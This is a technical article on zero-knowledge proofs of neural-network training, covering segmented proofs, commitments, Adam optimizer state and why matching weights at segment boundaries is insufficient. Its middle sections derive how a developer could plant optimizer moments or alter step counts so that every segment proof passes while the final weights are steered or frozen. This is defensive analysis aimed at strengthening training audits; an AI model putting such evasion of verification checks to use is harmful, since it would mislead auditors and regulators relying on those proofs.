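# Committing optimizer state, data order and schedules so that proved training segments join into one run

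## Background: training as a sequence of states, and what a proof of training shows

A proof of training is cryptographic evidence that a stated training procedure, run on stated data, produced a particular neural network. The developer who trained the network makes the proof, and an outsider, such as a customer or a regulator, can check it without seeing the network or the data and without repeating the work. Researchers have built such proofs for small networks and for single fine-tuning steps of language models with up to 13 billion weights. For a long run, the developer would probably make many proofs, each covering a segment of consecutive training steps. The outsider then needs some assurance that the segments belong to one continuous run, which depends on what the developer fixes in advance at each boundary between segments.

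### What happens in a training step

A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, its weights, plus a fixed recipe for turning an input into an output. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them slightly, over and over. One step goes like this:

1. The training program takes a batch, a small group of examples, from the dataset. For a language model these are stretches of text.
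2. It runs the network on the batch and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the predictions were poor. For a language model the loss adds up −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the word-piece that actually came next.
3. It works backwards through the network to get the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little.
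4. A routine called the optimizer uses the gradient to change the weights.

The simplest optimizer subtracts the gradient times a small number, the learning rate, from each weight. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 2, a weight of 1.0 becomes 0.8. Most large models are trained with more elaborate optimizers. Adam, the standard example, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient, and uses them to compute the change. These averages, called moments, are the optimizer state. For a model with 7 billion weights, they add 14 billion numbers that must be carried from each step to the next.

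Some other terms come up constantly:

- A schedule is the rule that gives the learning rate for each step number, often a short rise followed by a long decline.
- An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. Programs commonly reshuffle the data before each one.
- A seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator. The same seed gives the same "random" sequence, so it can settle the initial weights or the shuffling order.
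- A checkpoint is a copy of the run on disk, from which training can continue after a crash. Some checkpoints hold only the weights, which is enough for using the model but generally not for continuing the run exactly.

Everything stored that the next step reads makes up the training state: weights, optimizer state, counters, the position in the data, the state of the random generators, and some smaller items. Write S(t) for the training state before step t and B(t) for the batch. A step is then a function F:

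S(t+1) = F(S(t), B(t))

Published definitions of F differ in their inputs and outputs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) computes the new weights from the old weights, the gradient, the learning rate and the optimizer state, and returns only the weights. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) writes f(θ, s, d) = (θ′, s′), where θ is the weights, s the optimizer state and d the batch, so it also returns the new optimizer state. The choice of definition determines what a checker compares. If the real training step reads something that the formula leaves out, the formula no longer determines the result.

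If S(t) is complete and F always gives the same output for the same input, the starting state and the batches determine the entire run. Graphics processors don't guarantee the second condition without special settings. Stretches of training can also be joined. If one stretch leads from S(a) to S(b) and another from S(b) to S(c), the two together lead from S(a) to S(c), but only if every part of S(b) is the same in both.

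### The cryptography

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces an 810-gigabyte file of weights to 32 bytes, and changing one weight gives a completely different result.

A commitment is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names the two properties it needs, binding and hiding. Binding means the committer cannot later open the commitment to different data, such as another training dataset. Hiding means the value reveals nothing about the data. A plain hash is binding, but it hides guessable data badly because anyone can hash a guess and compare. Commitment schemes that need hiding therefore add randomness.

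A Merkle tree lets a developer commit to many items with a single hash, called the root. The developer hashes each item, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only the root remains. To show that one training example belongs to a committed dataset of about a billion, the developer needs only that example and the 30 neighbouring hashes on its path to the root.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For example, the statement might be "I know a whole number whose square is 49". The private value that makes the statement true is the witness, here 7 or −7. The proof shows that the prover has a suitable witness but not which one, and a prover with both may use either. In a proof of training, the same holds for any value that the prover supplies privately and that nothing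 else determines.

A proof system is sound if its verifier accepts a false statement only with a very small, stated probability. For example, nobody should be able to get a proof accepted for "I know a whole number whose square is 50". The probability comes from the verifier's random challenges. In many current systems, the prover turns the computation into polynomial equations over a finite field (roughly, whole numbers modulo a large prime), and the verifier tests them at random points. Liao and colleagues give the error of such a test as d/|F|, where d is the degree of the polynomial and |F| is the size of the field. With a field of about 2²⁵⁶ elements and a small d, a cheating prover would essentially never pass by luck.

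*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) gave the first formal statement of what a proof of training claims. The prover claims to hold a model matching one commitment and a dataset matching another, and claims that the model results from training on that dataset with a stated algorithm. The verifier receives the proof, both commitments, and the specification of the algorithm, including the number of steps, the learning rate and the batch size. The claim covers only what the specification mentions, and the proof does not establish that the data were good or that the model is safe.

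Liang and colleagues use the term "proof of training" differently, for a proof that a committed model reaches a certain loss on text that an auditor picks after the commitment. This takes far less computation (131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model, however long the training was), and for some purposes it may be all an auditor wants. But it leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer, so it gives no evidence about how the weights were produced, and it has no segments to join.

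A recursive proof shows that some new computation was done correctly and that an earlier proof passes verification. If the proof for step 2 includes a check of the proof for step 1, and the proof for step 3 includes a check of the proof for step 2, the verifier only has to check the newest proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system built on this principle. For an image network with 10 million weights, the proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of training steps. The developer doesn't have to fix that number beforehand. The prover still has to work through every step, which takes 22 minutes per step according to the preprint, or about 15 according to the figure that Liang and colleagues cite.

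### Why prove a run in segments

The main reason is the amount of computation that proving takes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes training as "long-running, stateful, often randomized", and therefore much harder to prove than a single use of a finished model. Early proofs were slow even for tiny models. Garg and colleagues needed about 70 minutes to prove the training of a logistic regression that takes roughly one second to train, not counting a preparatory phase they did not time.

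The most useful current figures concern LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, cite a proving time of two to four minutes per step for Liao and colleagues' system, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. When they ran that system on a 7-billion-weight model, a step took 38 seconds to prove with 64 tokens (word-pieces) of input and 253 seconds with 2,048. These proofs took 5,000 and 11,100 times as long, respectively, as the ordinary step on the same machine. Proving a step that trains all the weights should take longer still, since the proof would have to cover many more gradients and updates.

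Memory also limits how many steps one proof can cover. The witness for a training step includes every intermediate value and every gradient. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because the prover handles one layer at a time. An undivided proof of a hundred thousand steps is infeasible with current methods.

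Segments also let provers work in parallel. Training is sequential, because step 1,001 depends on the result of step 1,000. But once the run is over, or at least well ahead of the proving, the intermediate states are on disk, and different machines can start from different states. *zkDL* (2023), an early system for proving deep learning, used this by aggregating proofs of different layers and steps instead of making them in training order. If proving a step takes 253 seconds, one prover would need about 290 days for a run of 100,000 steps. A hundred provers with 1,000 steps each would need about three days, with the same total work plus the work of combining the proofs.

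A proof that starts from a stored state in the middle of a run is only conditional. It shows that if the run really was in the stored state at step 1,000, then correct training leads to the claimed final state at step 2,000. Only the preceding segment can establish that the run was in the stored state at step 1,000.

The last reason would apply even if proving took no compute. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes large runs as using hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months and making up to millions of weight updates. Runs this long stop when machines fail or operators step in, and the training program restarts by reading a saved state from disk. Each restart creates a boundary between segments, even if nobody planned one there.

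### Three ways of checking

A full proof of every step gives the strongest evidence. It relies only on cryptographic assumptions, anyone can check it, and the statement is false if even one step is wrong. But this approach has the overheads of a thousandfold or more described above, and nobody has come close to using it on the pre-training of a large language model.

Replay takes much less computation. The developer commits to the training state during the run, and a checker later picks steps at random, reruns them from the recorded state and compares the results. In Liu and Sharma's scheme, the record for each step holds short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after it, along with a hash of the batch. The verifier checks along the whole chain that each record's "after" fingerprints match the next record's "before" fingerprints, but replays only a sample of steps.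 For a model with 2 billion weights, they report at most 1.19 times the normal running time and 1.11 times the memory. The fast version depends on an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's own machines. Its guarantee is much weaker than a cryptographic one because it assumes the developer cannot forge that program's behaviour.

Sampling can miss cheating that is confined to a few steps. If the checker replays each step with probability p and k steps are wrong, it replays at least one wrong step with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, it catches a developer who cheats on 300 steps about 95% of the time, but catches one who cheats on a single step only 1% of the time. Whether that's acceptable depends on how much damage a single step can do, which is little for an ordinary update but might be a lot for an arbitrary change to the stored state.

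Attested hardware replaces mathematical proof with trust in a device. A chip with a protected area runs the training code, or some logging code, and signs a statement about what it ran. This is fast, but *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the assurance is only as good as the vendor and the platform. That may rule it out for checks between rival countries. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) objects that a handful of firms control the designs, and estimates that it would take six to ten years before chips made for verification could be in place.

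Most serious proposals mix these approaches. In Shavit's proposal, attested firmware saves occasional snapshots of the weights, and inspectors check them against a training transcript by rerunning parts of the training. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes capturing evidence with network taps and rerunning random samples in isolated facilities, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback once they mature. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the developer to publish Merkle roots during training and to give zero-knowledge proofs only for the steps an auditor selects. Within a selected step, the proof checks only a random sample of entries. A sample of 4,605 entries would miss a deviation affecting 1% of them with probability around 10⁻²⁰, but by the same arithmetic it would miss a deviation affecting one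 entry in ten thousand more often than not.

They estimate the developer's overhead at 2–10% of training, compared with a published estimate of roughly 500,000 times for proving everything. They also rate proving the backward pass at a realistic scale as the riskiest of their listed open problems. The overhead figures are projections for a system that doesn't exist yet.

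## Why matching weights at a boundary are not enough

With most optimizers, if a verifier compares only the weights where two segments meet, the prover can replace the rest of the training state at every boundary and each proof will still be valid.

### The joining argument

Write F[a→b](S) for the state that results from starting in state S at step a and following F up to step b. (This treats S as settling the batches too, which is right if S includes the position in the data and the specification fixes the data rule.) Let c(a) be the developer's commitment to the full training state at step a. The proof for the segment from a to b then establishes this:

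The prover knows states S and S′ such that c(a) opens to S, c(b) opens to S′, and S′ = F[a→b](S).

Suppose a run has boundaries at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. The argument that three such proofs cover the whole run is an induction:

1. The verifier checks that c(0) holds a starting state that the specification allows, for instance weights generated from a published seed and moments of zero. In Liu and Sharma's scheme the verifier has the entire starting state, optimizer state included, and ties the first record to it.
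2. Suppose c(a) holds the state that F reaches at step a from that start. The next proof uses the same c(a), so it begins from that state, and it shows that F leads from there to the state behind c(b). So c(b) also holds the state that F reaches from the start.

Applying the inductive step three times reaches step 3,000. The verifier only has to check three proofs and confirm that each segment's final commitment is the same string as the next segment's initial commitment.

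Each proof must show that the prover knows a state that hashes to c(a), because the existence of such a state establishes nothing. A 32-byte hash has far more possible inputs than outputs, so some state produces practically any hash value. Proof systems are therefore designed to have a stronger property called knowledge soundness. *Nova* (Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla) defines it through an extractor, an efficient procedure that recovers a valid witness from any prover that convinces the verifier. If extractors recovered two different states for the same c(a) from the proofs on either side of the boundary, they would have opened one commitment in two ways, which the commitment's binding property makes infeasible.

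Errors add up slowly across proofs. If each proof accepts a false claim with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the chance that a hundred proofs let at least one through is below 2⁻⁹³ plus the chance of breaking the commitment. For recursive proofs, Kothapalli and colleagues treat the number of steps as a constant in their definition, because the known extractors get polynomially slower with each added level of recursion. They also note that nobody knows of an attack that exploits deep recursion, so this is probably a gap in the theory and not a practical weakness.

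### What weights-only commitments leave open

Now split the training state into the weights θ and everything else, r: the moments, the counters, the position in the data, the state of the random generators. Number the four boundaries 0 to 3 and call the three segments F₁, F₂ and F₃. With full-state commitments the three proofs together establish:

∃ r₀, r₁, r₂, r₃ such that the specification allows r₀, and
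(θ₁, r₁) = F₁(θ₀, r₀), (θ₂, r₂) = F₂(θ₁, r₁), (θ₃, r₃) = F₃(θ₂, r₂).

If the commitments cover only the weights, the proofs establish three separate statements:

- ∃ r₀, r₁ such that (θ₁, r₁) = F₁(θ₀, r₀)
- ∃ r₁\*, r₂ such that (θ₂, r₂) = F₂(θ₁, r₁\*)
- ∃ r₂\*, r₃ such that (θ₃, r₃) = F₃(θ₂, r₂\*)

The missing equalities are r₁ = r₁\* and r₂ = r₂\*. r₀ is also unconstrained unless the specification constrains it. Separate existence claims can be true of different things. If some train leaves London at nine and some train reaches Edinburgh at half past one, it doesn't follow that any train travels from London to Edinburgh.

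A toy optimizer with one weight and one running average shows the effect. At each step, the new average is half the old average plus half the gradient, and the weight decreases by 0.1 times the new average. Suppose the gradient is always 4, each segment is one step long, and the run starts with a weight of 1.0 and an average of 0.

| Segment | Continuous run: average | Continuous run: weight | Spliced run: average | Spliced run: weight |
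|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 2 | 1.0 → 0.8 | 0 → 2 | 1.0 → 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 → 3 | 0.8 → 0.5 | −8 → −2 | 0.8 → 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 → 3.5 | 0.5 → 0.15 | 2 → 3 | 1.0 → 0.7 |

Every row of the spliced run obeys the update rule, and its weights match at both boundaries (0.8 and 0.8, then 1.0 and 1.0). The averages don't match, because the prover replaced 2 with −8 at one boundary and −2 with 2 at the other. The final weight is 0.7, whereas continuous training gives 0.15. In this example, gradients of 4 could never produce an average of −8, so anyone who saw that value would object, but a zero-knowledge proof hides it. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, for instance, the auditor learns one number and no intermediate values. How far a prover can exploit this in a real optimizer depends on the segment length and Adam's settings.

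Liu and Sharma treat substituting the optimizer state as a real attack. Their soundness proof divides invalid updates into those with wrong weights, wrong optimizer state, or both. An update with correct weights but wrong optimizer state would pass any comparison of weights, so their chain of fingerprints also covers the optimizer state.

Anyone who splits a large computation to prove it has the same obligation. In *HEKATON*, Rosenberg, Mopuri and colleagues (2024) cut a circuit into pieces, have different machines prove the pieces in parallel, and aggregate the results into a single proof. Some values computed in one piece are inputs to another, and without a further check the prover could use different values on the two sides of a cut. So they route all of these shared values through a common memory and prove that the reads agree with the writes. They expect a good partition to have very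 few shared values. Many more values cross a boundary in a training run. With Adam, there are three for every trained weight, and a weights-only check compares only one of them.

### Free values and values that a rule fixes

Many of the private values a prover supplies are harmless because the prover has no choice about them. For example, the weights and the batch determine the network's intermediate results. The learning rate at step 1,500 needs no commitment of its own if the specification contains the schedule and the proof establishes that this is step 1,500. Starting the optimizer's moments at zero is harmless for the same reason, provided that the proof checks that they are zero.

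No short rule gives the moments at step 1,000, because they depend on the gradients of all the earlier steps. The proof therefore has to take them from the preceding segment. A reasonable test for any private value is whether, with everything public held fixed, two different choices of it could both pass verification and lead to different final weights. If they could, the specification has to permit that choice openly or the design has to remove it.

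The standard definition of recursive proving has two slots that correspond to this distinction. Kothapalli and colleagues write one step as

zᵢ = F(zᵢ₋₁, ωᵢ₋₁)

where z is the value that the computation carries forward and ω is an auxiliary input that the prover may pick anew at each step. From a successful prover the extractor recovers only the ω values. Each z then follows by calculation from z₀, so once the start is fixed, the prover can influence z only through ω. The prover can set ω to anything that passes whatever checks F contains. A training batch can reasonably go into ω, with a check inside F that it comes from the committed dataset and is the batch that the data rule calls for. The moments have to go into z. An engineer who puts them into ω, and has F return only the new weights, will get a perfectly sound proof of a statement that nobody wanted. The cryptography has no way of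 detecting the mistake.

This mistake is easy to make when extending an older design. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, produces a commitment to the model after each iteration of mini-batch gradient descent. Plain gradient descent keeps no averages, so a commitment to the weights covers all the state the optimizer carries between iterations. If someone replaces gradient descent with Adam and leaves the commitment as it was, the commitment omits Adam's running averages.

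### Setting the moments to zero at every boundary

Requiring every segment to start with the optimizer's moments at zero would close the gap for the moments, because the prover could no longer choose them. The boundary would then need no commitment to optimizer state, but the data position and the random number generators would still need their own rules.

But the proofs now describe a different training procedure, one that resets the optimizer's state at each boundary. In the toy example, the average would go from 0 to 2 in every segment, and the weight would fall from 1.0 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, whereas the continuous run ends at 0.15. With Adam, the effect is easiest to see on the first step after a reset. Adam corrects its averages for having started at zero, so if the step counter restarts as well, the corrected averages are exactly the current gradient g and its square g². The update divides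 g by the square root of g², which leaves only the sign. Every weight with a non-negligible gradient therefore moves by about the full learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. If each segment were a single step, every update would work this way, and past gradients would have no effect on it.

A developer who trained normally can't make the run provable afterwards by resetting the optimizer's moments to zero at each boundary. Running F from the true weights at step 1,000 with zero moments generally gives different weights at step 2,000 from those the run produced, so no valid proof exists for the real model. The developer would have to train with the resets from the beginning.

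Resetting the optimizer at segment boundaries is legitimate if the specification includes the resets and fixes their positions in advance. For example, a procedure that resets the optimizer every 1,000 steps is well defined, although whether it trains good models is an empirical question. If the positions were not fixed in advance, the prover could choose the boundaries after seeing how the run went and regain some of the freedom that the rule was meant to remove.

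### A published design: Verifiable Fine-Tuning

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for proving LoRA fine-tuning with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The protocol was clearly designed with optimizer state in mind, so it is a useful example of how hard that state is to constrain. The trainer proves each step separately. A recursive procedure folds the step proofs into one proof per epoch, and the epoch proofs into one final proof. The verifier's public inputs are a hash h₀ of the initial weights, a description of the training program, and a commitment to the dataset. The optimizer states stay private.

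Their formal claim is that there exist batches consistent with the sampling rule, and "internal traces" (mₜ, vₜ) of the two moments, such that the AdamW equations hold at every step from 0 to T − 1 and lead from h₀ to the final hash. This is the right form for the claim, because a single trace runs through all the steps. Step 5 must use the moments that step 4 produces, so the missing equalities are implicit. But the claim doesn't specify m₀ and v₀, and neither does the description of the training program, which covers the loss, the optimizer, the schedule, the numerical precision and several other things. Most implementers would set the starting moments to zero out of habit, but a prover who started from other values would still satisfy the claim as written.

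The next question is whether the step proofs add up to that claim. Akgül and colleagues have the trainer commit to (mₜ, vₜ) and link consecutive steps with a hash chain, while each step proof checks the AdamW transition. If the chain included the moment commitments, that would be enough. But the only chain for which they give a formula is a chain of model digests, and they define the digest in two ways. It first appears as hₜ = H(θₜ), a hash of the weights. A few lines later it is

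hₜ₊₁ = H(hₜ ‖ H(Δₜ) ‖ ηₜ ‖ metaₜ)

where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end, Δₜ is the update, ηₜ is the learning rate, and metaₜ holds a commitment to the batch together with the step, epoch and schedule identifiers. These can't both be right. Two runs that arrive at the same weights by different routes have the same digest under the weights-only definition and different digests under the chained one. Neither version contains the moments.

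Recording the weight update doesn't determine AdamW's moments, because the update depends on them through a ratio, roughly m/√v after the correction for starting at zero. A weight with m = 1 and √v = 2 gets practically the same change as one with m = 2 and √v = 4, but their next updates would differ.

The aggregation algorithm verifies each step proof against the program description and the dataset commitment, extracts the boundary digests (hₜ, hₜ₊₁) and any certificate about data quotas, and folds the proofs together. The moment commitments aren't among the things it extracts. (The algorithm also has no line testing that one step's final digest equals the next step's initial digest. Presumably the folding circuit does this.)

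So the design fixes the initial weights, the dataset, the program's constants and the arithmetic inside each step. It leaves the implementer to decide:

- what the moments are at step 0
- which definition of hₜ to use
- whether a step proof outputs its moment commitments or keeps them internal
- whether the folding circuit compares those commitments between neighbouring steps

If an implementer outputs the moment commitments, compares them across neighbouring proofs, and fixes the starting moments at zero, the proofs support the whole-run claim, at least for the optimizer. Following the algorithm literally links the proofs only by their weights. Each step proof would then show a correct transition from some pair of moments to another, but the moments would not have to match between neighbouring proofs. Because the protocol proves steps one at a time, the prover could substitute new moments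 at any of the 9,999 internal boundaries in a 10,000-step epoch.

The security analysis doesn't make clear which version Akgül and colleagues had in mind. They list modified optimizer states among the attacks they consider and say that the AdamW equations prevent them. Those equations relate the moments before a step to the moments after it, so they rule out a false transition but not a correct transition from false starting moments. Akgül and colleagues rely on the hash chain and the boundary checks in the recursion to guard against skipped or duplicated steps, and the same mechanism would protect the moments if the digests covered them.

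Their experiments don't resolve it either. They injected learning-rate spikes and altered β₂, the constant that sets how quickly old values fade from Adam's average of squared gradients, and the proofs failed as they should. Both changes conflict with constants in the program description, so a proof of a single step is enough to detect them. They report no attempt to pair two valid step proofs with matching weights but different moments, which would have distinguished the two implementations.

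## How far unchecked optimizer moments can move the weights

With Adam's usual settings, a prover who can choose the moments at a boundary can move every weight to almost any value within about a hundred steps, while every step obeys the update rule. Range checks on the moments reduce this freedom considerably but don't remove it. The finished model's performance doesn't reliably reveal such tampering either, because runs that accidentally lose their moments usually end up only slightly different.

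### The AdamW equations

AdamW handles each weight separately. Write θ for one weight, g for its gradient and t for the step number. In the form used by Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, one step is:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ₋₁ − η · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

- m supplies the direction of the update. β₁ is usually 0.9, so m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients.
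- v supplies the scale. With β₂ = 0.999 it reflects roughly the last thousand steps. Dividing by √v gives weights with large gradients and weights with small gradients steps of similar size.
- t sets the size of the correction for the averages having started at zero, which fades to almost nothing after a few thousand steps.
- η is the learning rate, λ sets how fast weights shrink towards zero, and ε is a tiny constant (often 10⁻⁸) that prevents division by zero.

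*Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (Zhang, Song et al., 2026) uses m = 2 × 10⁻⁵ and v = 10⁻⁹ as representative values. With these values, m/√v is 0.63, so the weight moves by about 0.6η per step.

### What a prover can do with free moments

The following calculation comes from the equations above, not from a published attack. Suppose the run is late in training, so the bias correction is negligible, and ignore ε. At a boundary the prover picks m and v for some weight, with v large enough to swamp the new gradients. After k steps the stored values are about β₁ᵏm and β₂ᵏv, and the update at step k is

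−η · β₁ᵏm / √(β₂ᵏv) = −η · (m/√v) · rᵏ, where r = β₁/√β₂.

Adding up all the steps gives a total shift of

−η · (m/√v) · r/(1 − r).

For β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, r is 0.9005 and the weight shifts by about 9.05η for each unit of m/√v. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, moving a weight by 0.01 therefore requires |m|/√v to be about 111. For example, the prover could set v to 10⁻⁷ and m to −0.035. The first step moves the weight up by 0.001, and 90% of the shift is complete after 22 steps. After 100 steps, the planted m has shrunk to about 10⁻⁶ in magnitude, well below ordinary values.

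Every step in this sequence follows the AdamW equations, so it passes a segment proof. It also passes checks for numerical overflow, because Akgül and colleagues recommend 12 to 16 integer bits for the numbers inside their proofs, which leaves room for values in the thousands.

The prover can choose a different m for each weight. To reach some other set of weights, perhaps those of a model trained on undeclared data, they can calculate the shift each weight needs and set its m accordingly. New gradients and rounding add a small error. One substitution at the last boundary is enough, as long as the learning rate there isn't zero. So if the commitments cover only the weights, the earlier segments barely constrain the final model.

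A large v also nearly freezes a weight. If √v is a hundred times its honest value, ordinary gradients produce updates about a hundredth of the normal size. The planted v decays by only 0.1% per step, so updates take about 9,200 steps to return to their normal size. A prover could therefore neutralise a stretch of required training by inflating v for all the weights at the start of the segment. Apart from weight decay, the model would then barely change during that segment.

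### Checking whether the moments are plausible

Some pairs of m and v could never come from real gradients, and a proof could reject them. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that when both averages start at zero, |m| is at most a constant K times √v. If β₁² is smaller than β₂, summing the series gives

K² = (1 − β₁)² / [(1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂)].

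K is about 7.27 for the usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Reaching it would take a long run of gradients that all have the same sign and grow by 11% per step, so ordinary ratios are far lower. *On a Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer* (2021) proves that bias correction never raises the ratio when β₂ ≥ 2β₁ − β₁². The usual settings meet this condition, so the limit also holds early in training.

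A proof that enforced this limit for every weight would cap the shift from one substitution at 7.27 × 9.05η, or about 66η. The cap depends on β₂. The table uses β₁ = 0.9 throughout and compares the example above with two settings from real training runs. The middle row uses the tuned AdamW settings for a 520-million-weight model in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), and the last row uses those of Kim's 101-million-weight model.

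| β₂ | Learning rate η | Shift per unit of m/√v | Largest honest m/√v | Largest shift per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.00001 | 9.05η | 7.27 | 66η = 0.0007 |
| 0.98 | 0.008 | 10.0η | 1.70 | 17η = 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.0006 | 12.1η | 1.16 | 14η = 0.008 |

GPT-style networks commonly start with random weights whose standard deviation is 0.02, so a shift of 0.14 is seven times that, and even 0.008 is substantial. But 66η is only as far as 66 full-size steps would move a weight, and a segment might contain a thousand steps, so the check seems fairly useful when boundaries are rare. Its main weakness is that it doesn't restrict the direction of the shift, so the prover can push a weight the same way at every boundary, whereas honest updates partly cancel out. At η = 10⁻⁵, sixteen boundaries are enough to produce the shift of 0.01 in the earlier example.

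Short segments make this much worse. If each proof covers a single step, as in Akgül and colleagues' protocol, the prover can plant new moments before every step and move each weight by about 6.5η per step in any direction. That is roughly ten times the ordinary rate. The check also doesn't prevent freezing, because a larger v makes the ratio smaller.

Other published limits on Adam's updates also depend on the starting moments. A proof in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) requires m₀² ≤ v₀. In *Uniform a priori bounds and error analysis* (2026), the bound on the update, measured in learning rates, includes an extra term |m₀|/(ε(1 − β₁)) when m starts away from zero. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and β₁ = 0.9, a starting m of 2 × 10⁻⁵ adds 20,000 to the bound. These bounds therefore can't be relied on for a segment in the middle of a run unless something ties that segment's starting moments to the previous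 segment.

Gradient clipping doesn't stop a planted m from moving the weights. Clipping scales down gradients that exceed a threshold before they enter the averages, but the planted m is already in the averages. Even if the next gradient is zero, the weight still moves by η · β₁m/√(β₂v).

Clipping makes another plausibility check possible. If the specification limits the length of the whole gradient vector to C, then in an honest run the vector of all the m values has length at most C, and the v values add up to at most C². In a run whose gradients are usually near the threshold, checking these limits would prevent the prover from freezing the whole model or giving every weight a ratio of 7.27. The prover could still give every weight a ratio of 1, which would move each one by about 9η in either direction, or make larger changes to a small subset of weights.

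### The step count is part of the state

Ignoring ε, the bias correction multiplies every weight's update by the same factor:

cₜ = √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ).

This factor is close to 1 late in training, but only if the stored t matches the age of the averages. A mismatch can arise in two ways.

If a segment starts with zero moments but keeps the old step count, then after one step m is 0.1g and v is 0.001g². The old count leaves both practically uncorrected, so the update is 0.1/√0.001 = 3.16 learning rates instead of 1. If the gradient stays constant, the update grows to about 6.6 learning rates around step 12 and is still 3.2 at step 100. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) derives the same initial factor, √10, for a sudden jump in the gradient large enough to make the old averages negligible.

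If a segment keeps the old moments but resets the step count, the bias correction inflates averages that don't need it. On the first step it multiplies m by 10 and √v by 31.6, so the update is 0.32 times its proper size. That factor falls to 0.15 around step 12 and reaches 0.8 only after about a thousand steps.

With β₂ = 0.95, both errors change direction. The first update is 0.45 times its proper size in the first case and 2.24 times its proper size in the second, so an implementer can't assume that restarting the count is the cautious choice.

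A prover who can choose the step counter t at each segment boundary can covertly change the size of every update, even if the moments are committed. The same counter may also determine the learning rate taken from the schedule, which gives the prover a second way to change the update size.

Ellis and colleagues showed that resetting the count, a single integer, can greatly change the outcome of a run. They trained agents on ten Atari games, where the training target changes abruptly from time to time. Ordinary Adam scored 28.8% on a scale relative to human performance. Resetting both the moments and the count at each change scored 23.5%, while resetting only the count scored 65.7%. I wouldn't expect similar gains in language-model training, which has no such regular target changes.

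### What happens when a run loses its moments by accident

Several groups have measured what happens when a run continues with missing or mismatched moments. The clearest case of immediate damage is in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026), in which Xiao, Wu and colleagues trained a language model with 240 million weights while keeping only a quarter of the connections active. Every 100 steps, the program removed some connections and activated others, which started with zero moments at a high step count (the 3.16 case). The loss jumped after each change. Removing connections without adding any caused no jumps, and preserving the moments of the added connections largely or entirely eliminated the jumps. Giving each new connection its own step count while gradually raising its learning rate also suppressed them.

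Moments can also be present but out of date. *COPUS* (2026) reports that loss spikes occur when a run switches to a larger batch and a higher learning rate, because v still reflects the earlier gradients. The spikes disappeared within a few steps without intervention.

The effect on the finished model is usually small. In *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained a 100-million-weight language model and set both moments to zero every 1,000 steps. With the moments stored at full precision, the final loss rose from 3.155 to 3.161. With the moments stored in 8 bits, the same kind of reset helped, because coarse rounding had left the averages stuck at old values. These results suggest that, at least at this scale, resetting the optimizer at every segment boundary as a declared part of the procedure would do little harm.

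Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, found a larger effect when fine-tuning a GPT-2-style model for 1,500 steps with interruptions. The paper measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. Restoring the full state after each interruption gave 24.863, exactly the same as an uninterrupted run. Dropping both moments and then gradually raising the learning rate gave 25.609 with frequent short interruptions and 25.211 with long ones. The gradual rise, rather than the missing moments, may account for part of that difference.

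| Experiment | Change | Full state | Changed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topollai and Choromanska, 100M language model | Both moments zeroed every 1,000 steps | Loss 3.155 | Loss 3.161 |
| Mitra, GPT-2-style model | Both moments dropped at short, frequent interruptions | Perplexity 24.863 | Perplexity 25.609 |
| Mitra, GPT-2-style model | Both moments dropped at long interruptions | Perplexity 24.863 | Perplexity 25.211 |
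| Mitra, image classifier using SGD with momentum | Momentum dropped at short, frequent interruptions | Accuracy 86.07% | Accuracy 85.50% |
| Kim, 31M language model | Both moments reset once, with a new learning-rate schedule | Perplexity 23.92 | Perplexity 23.27 |

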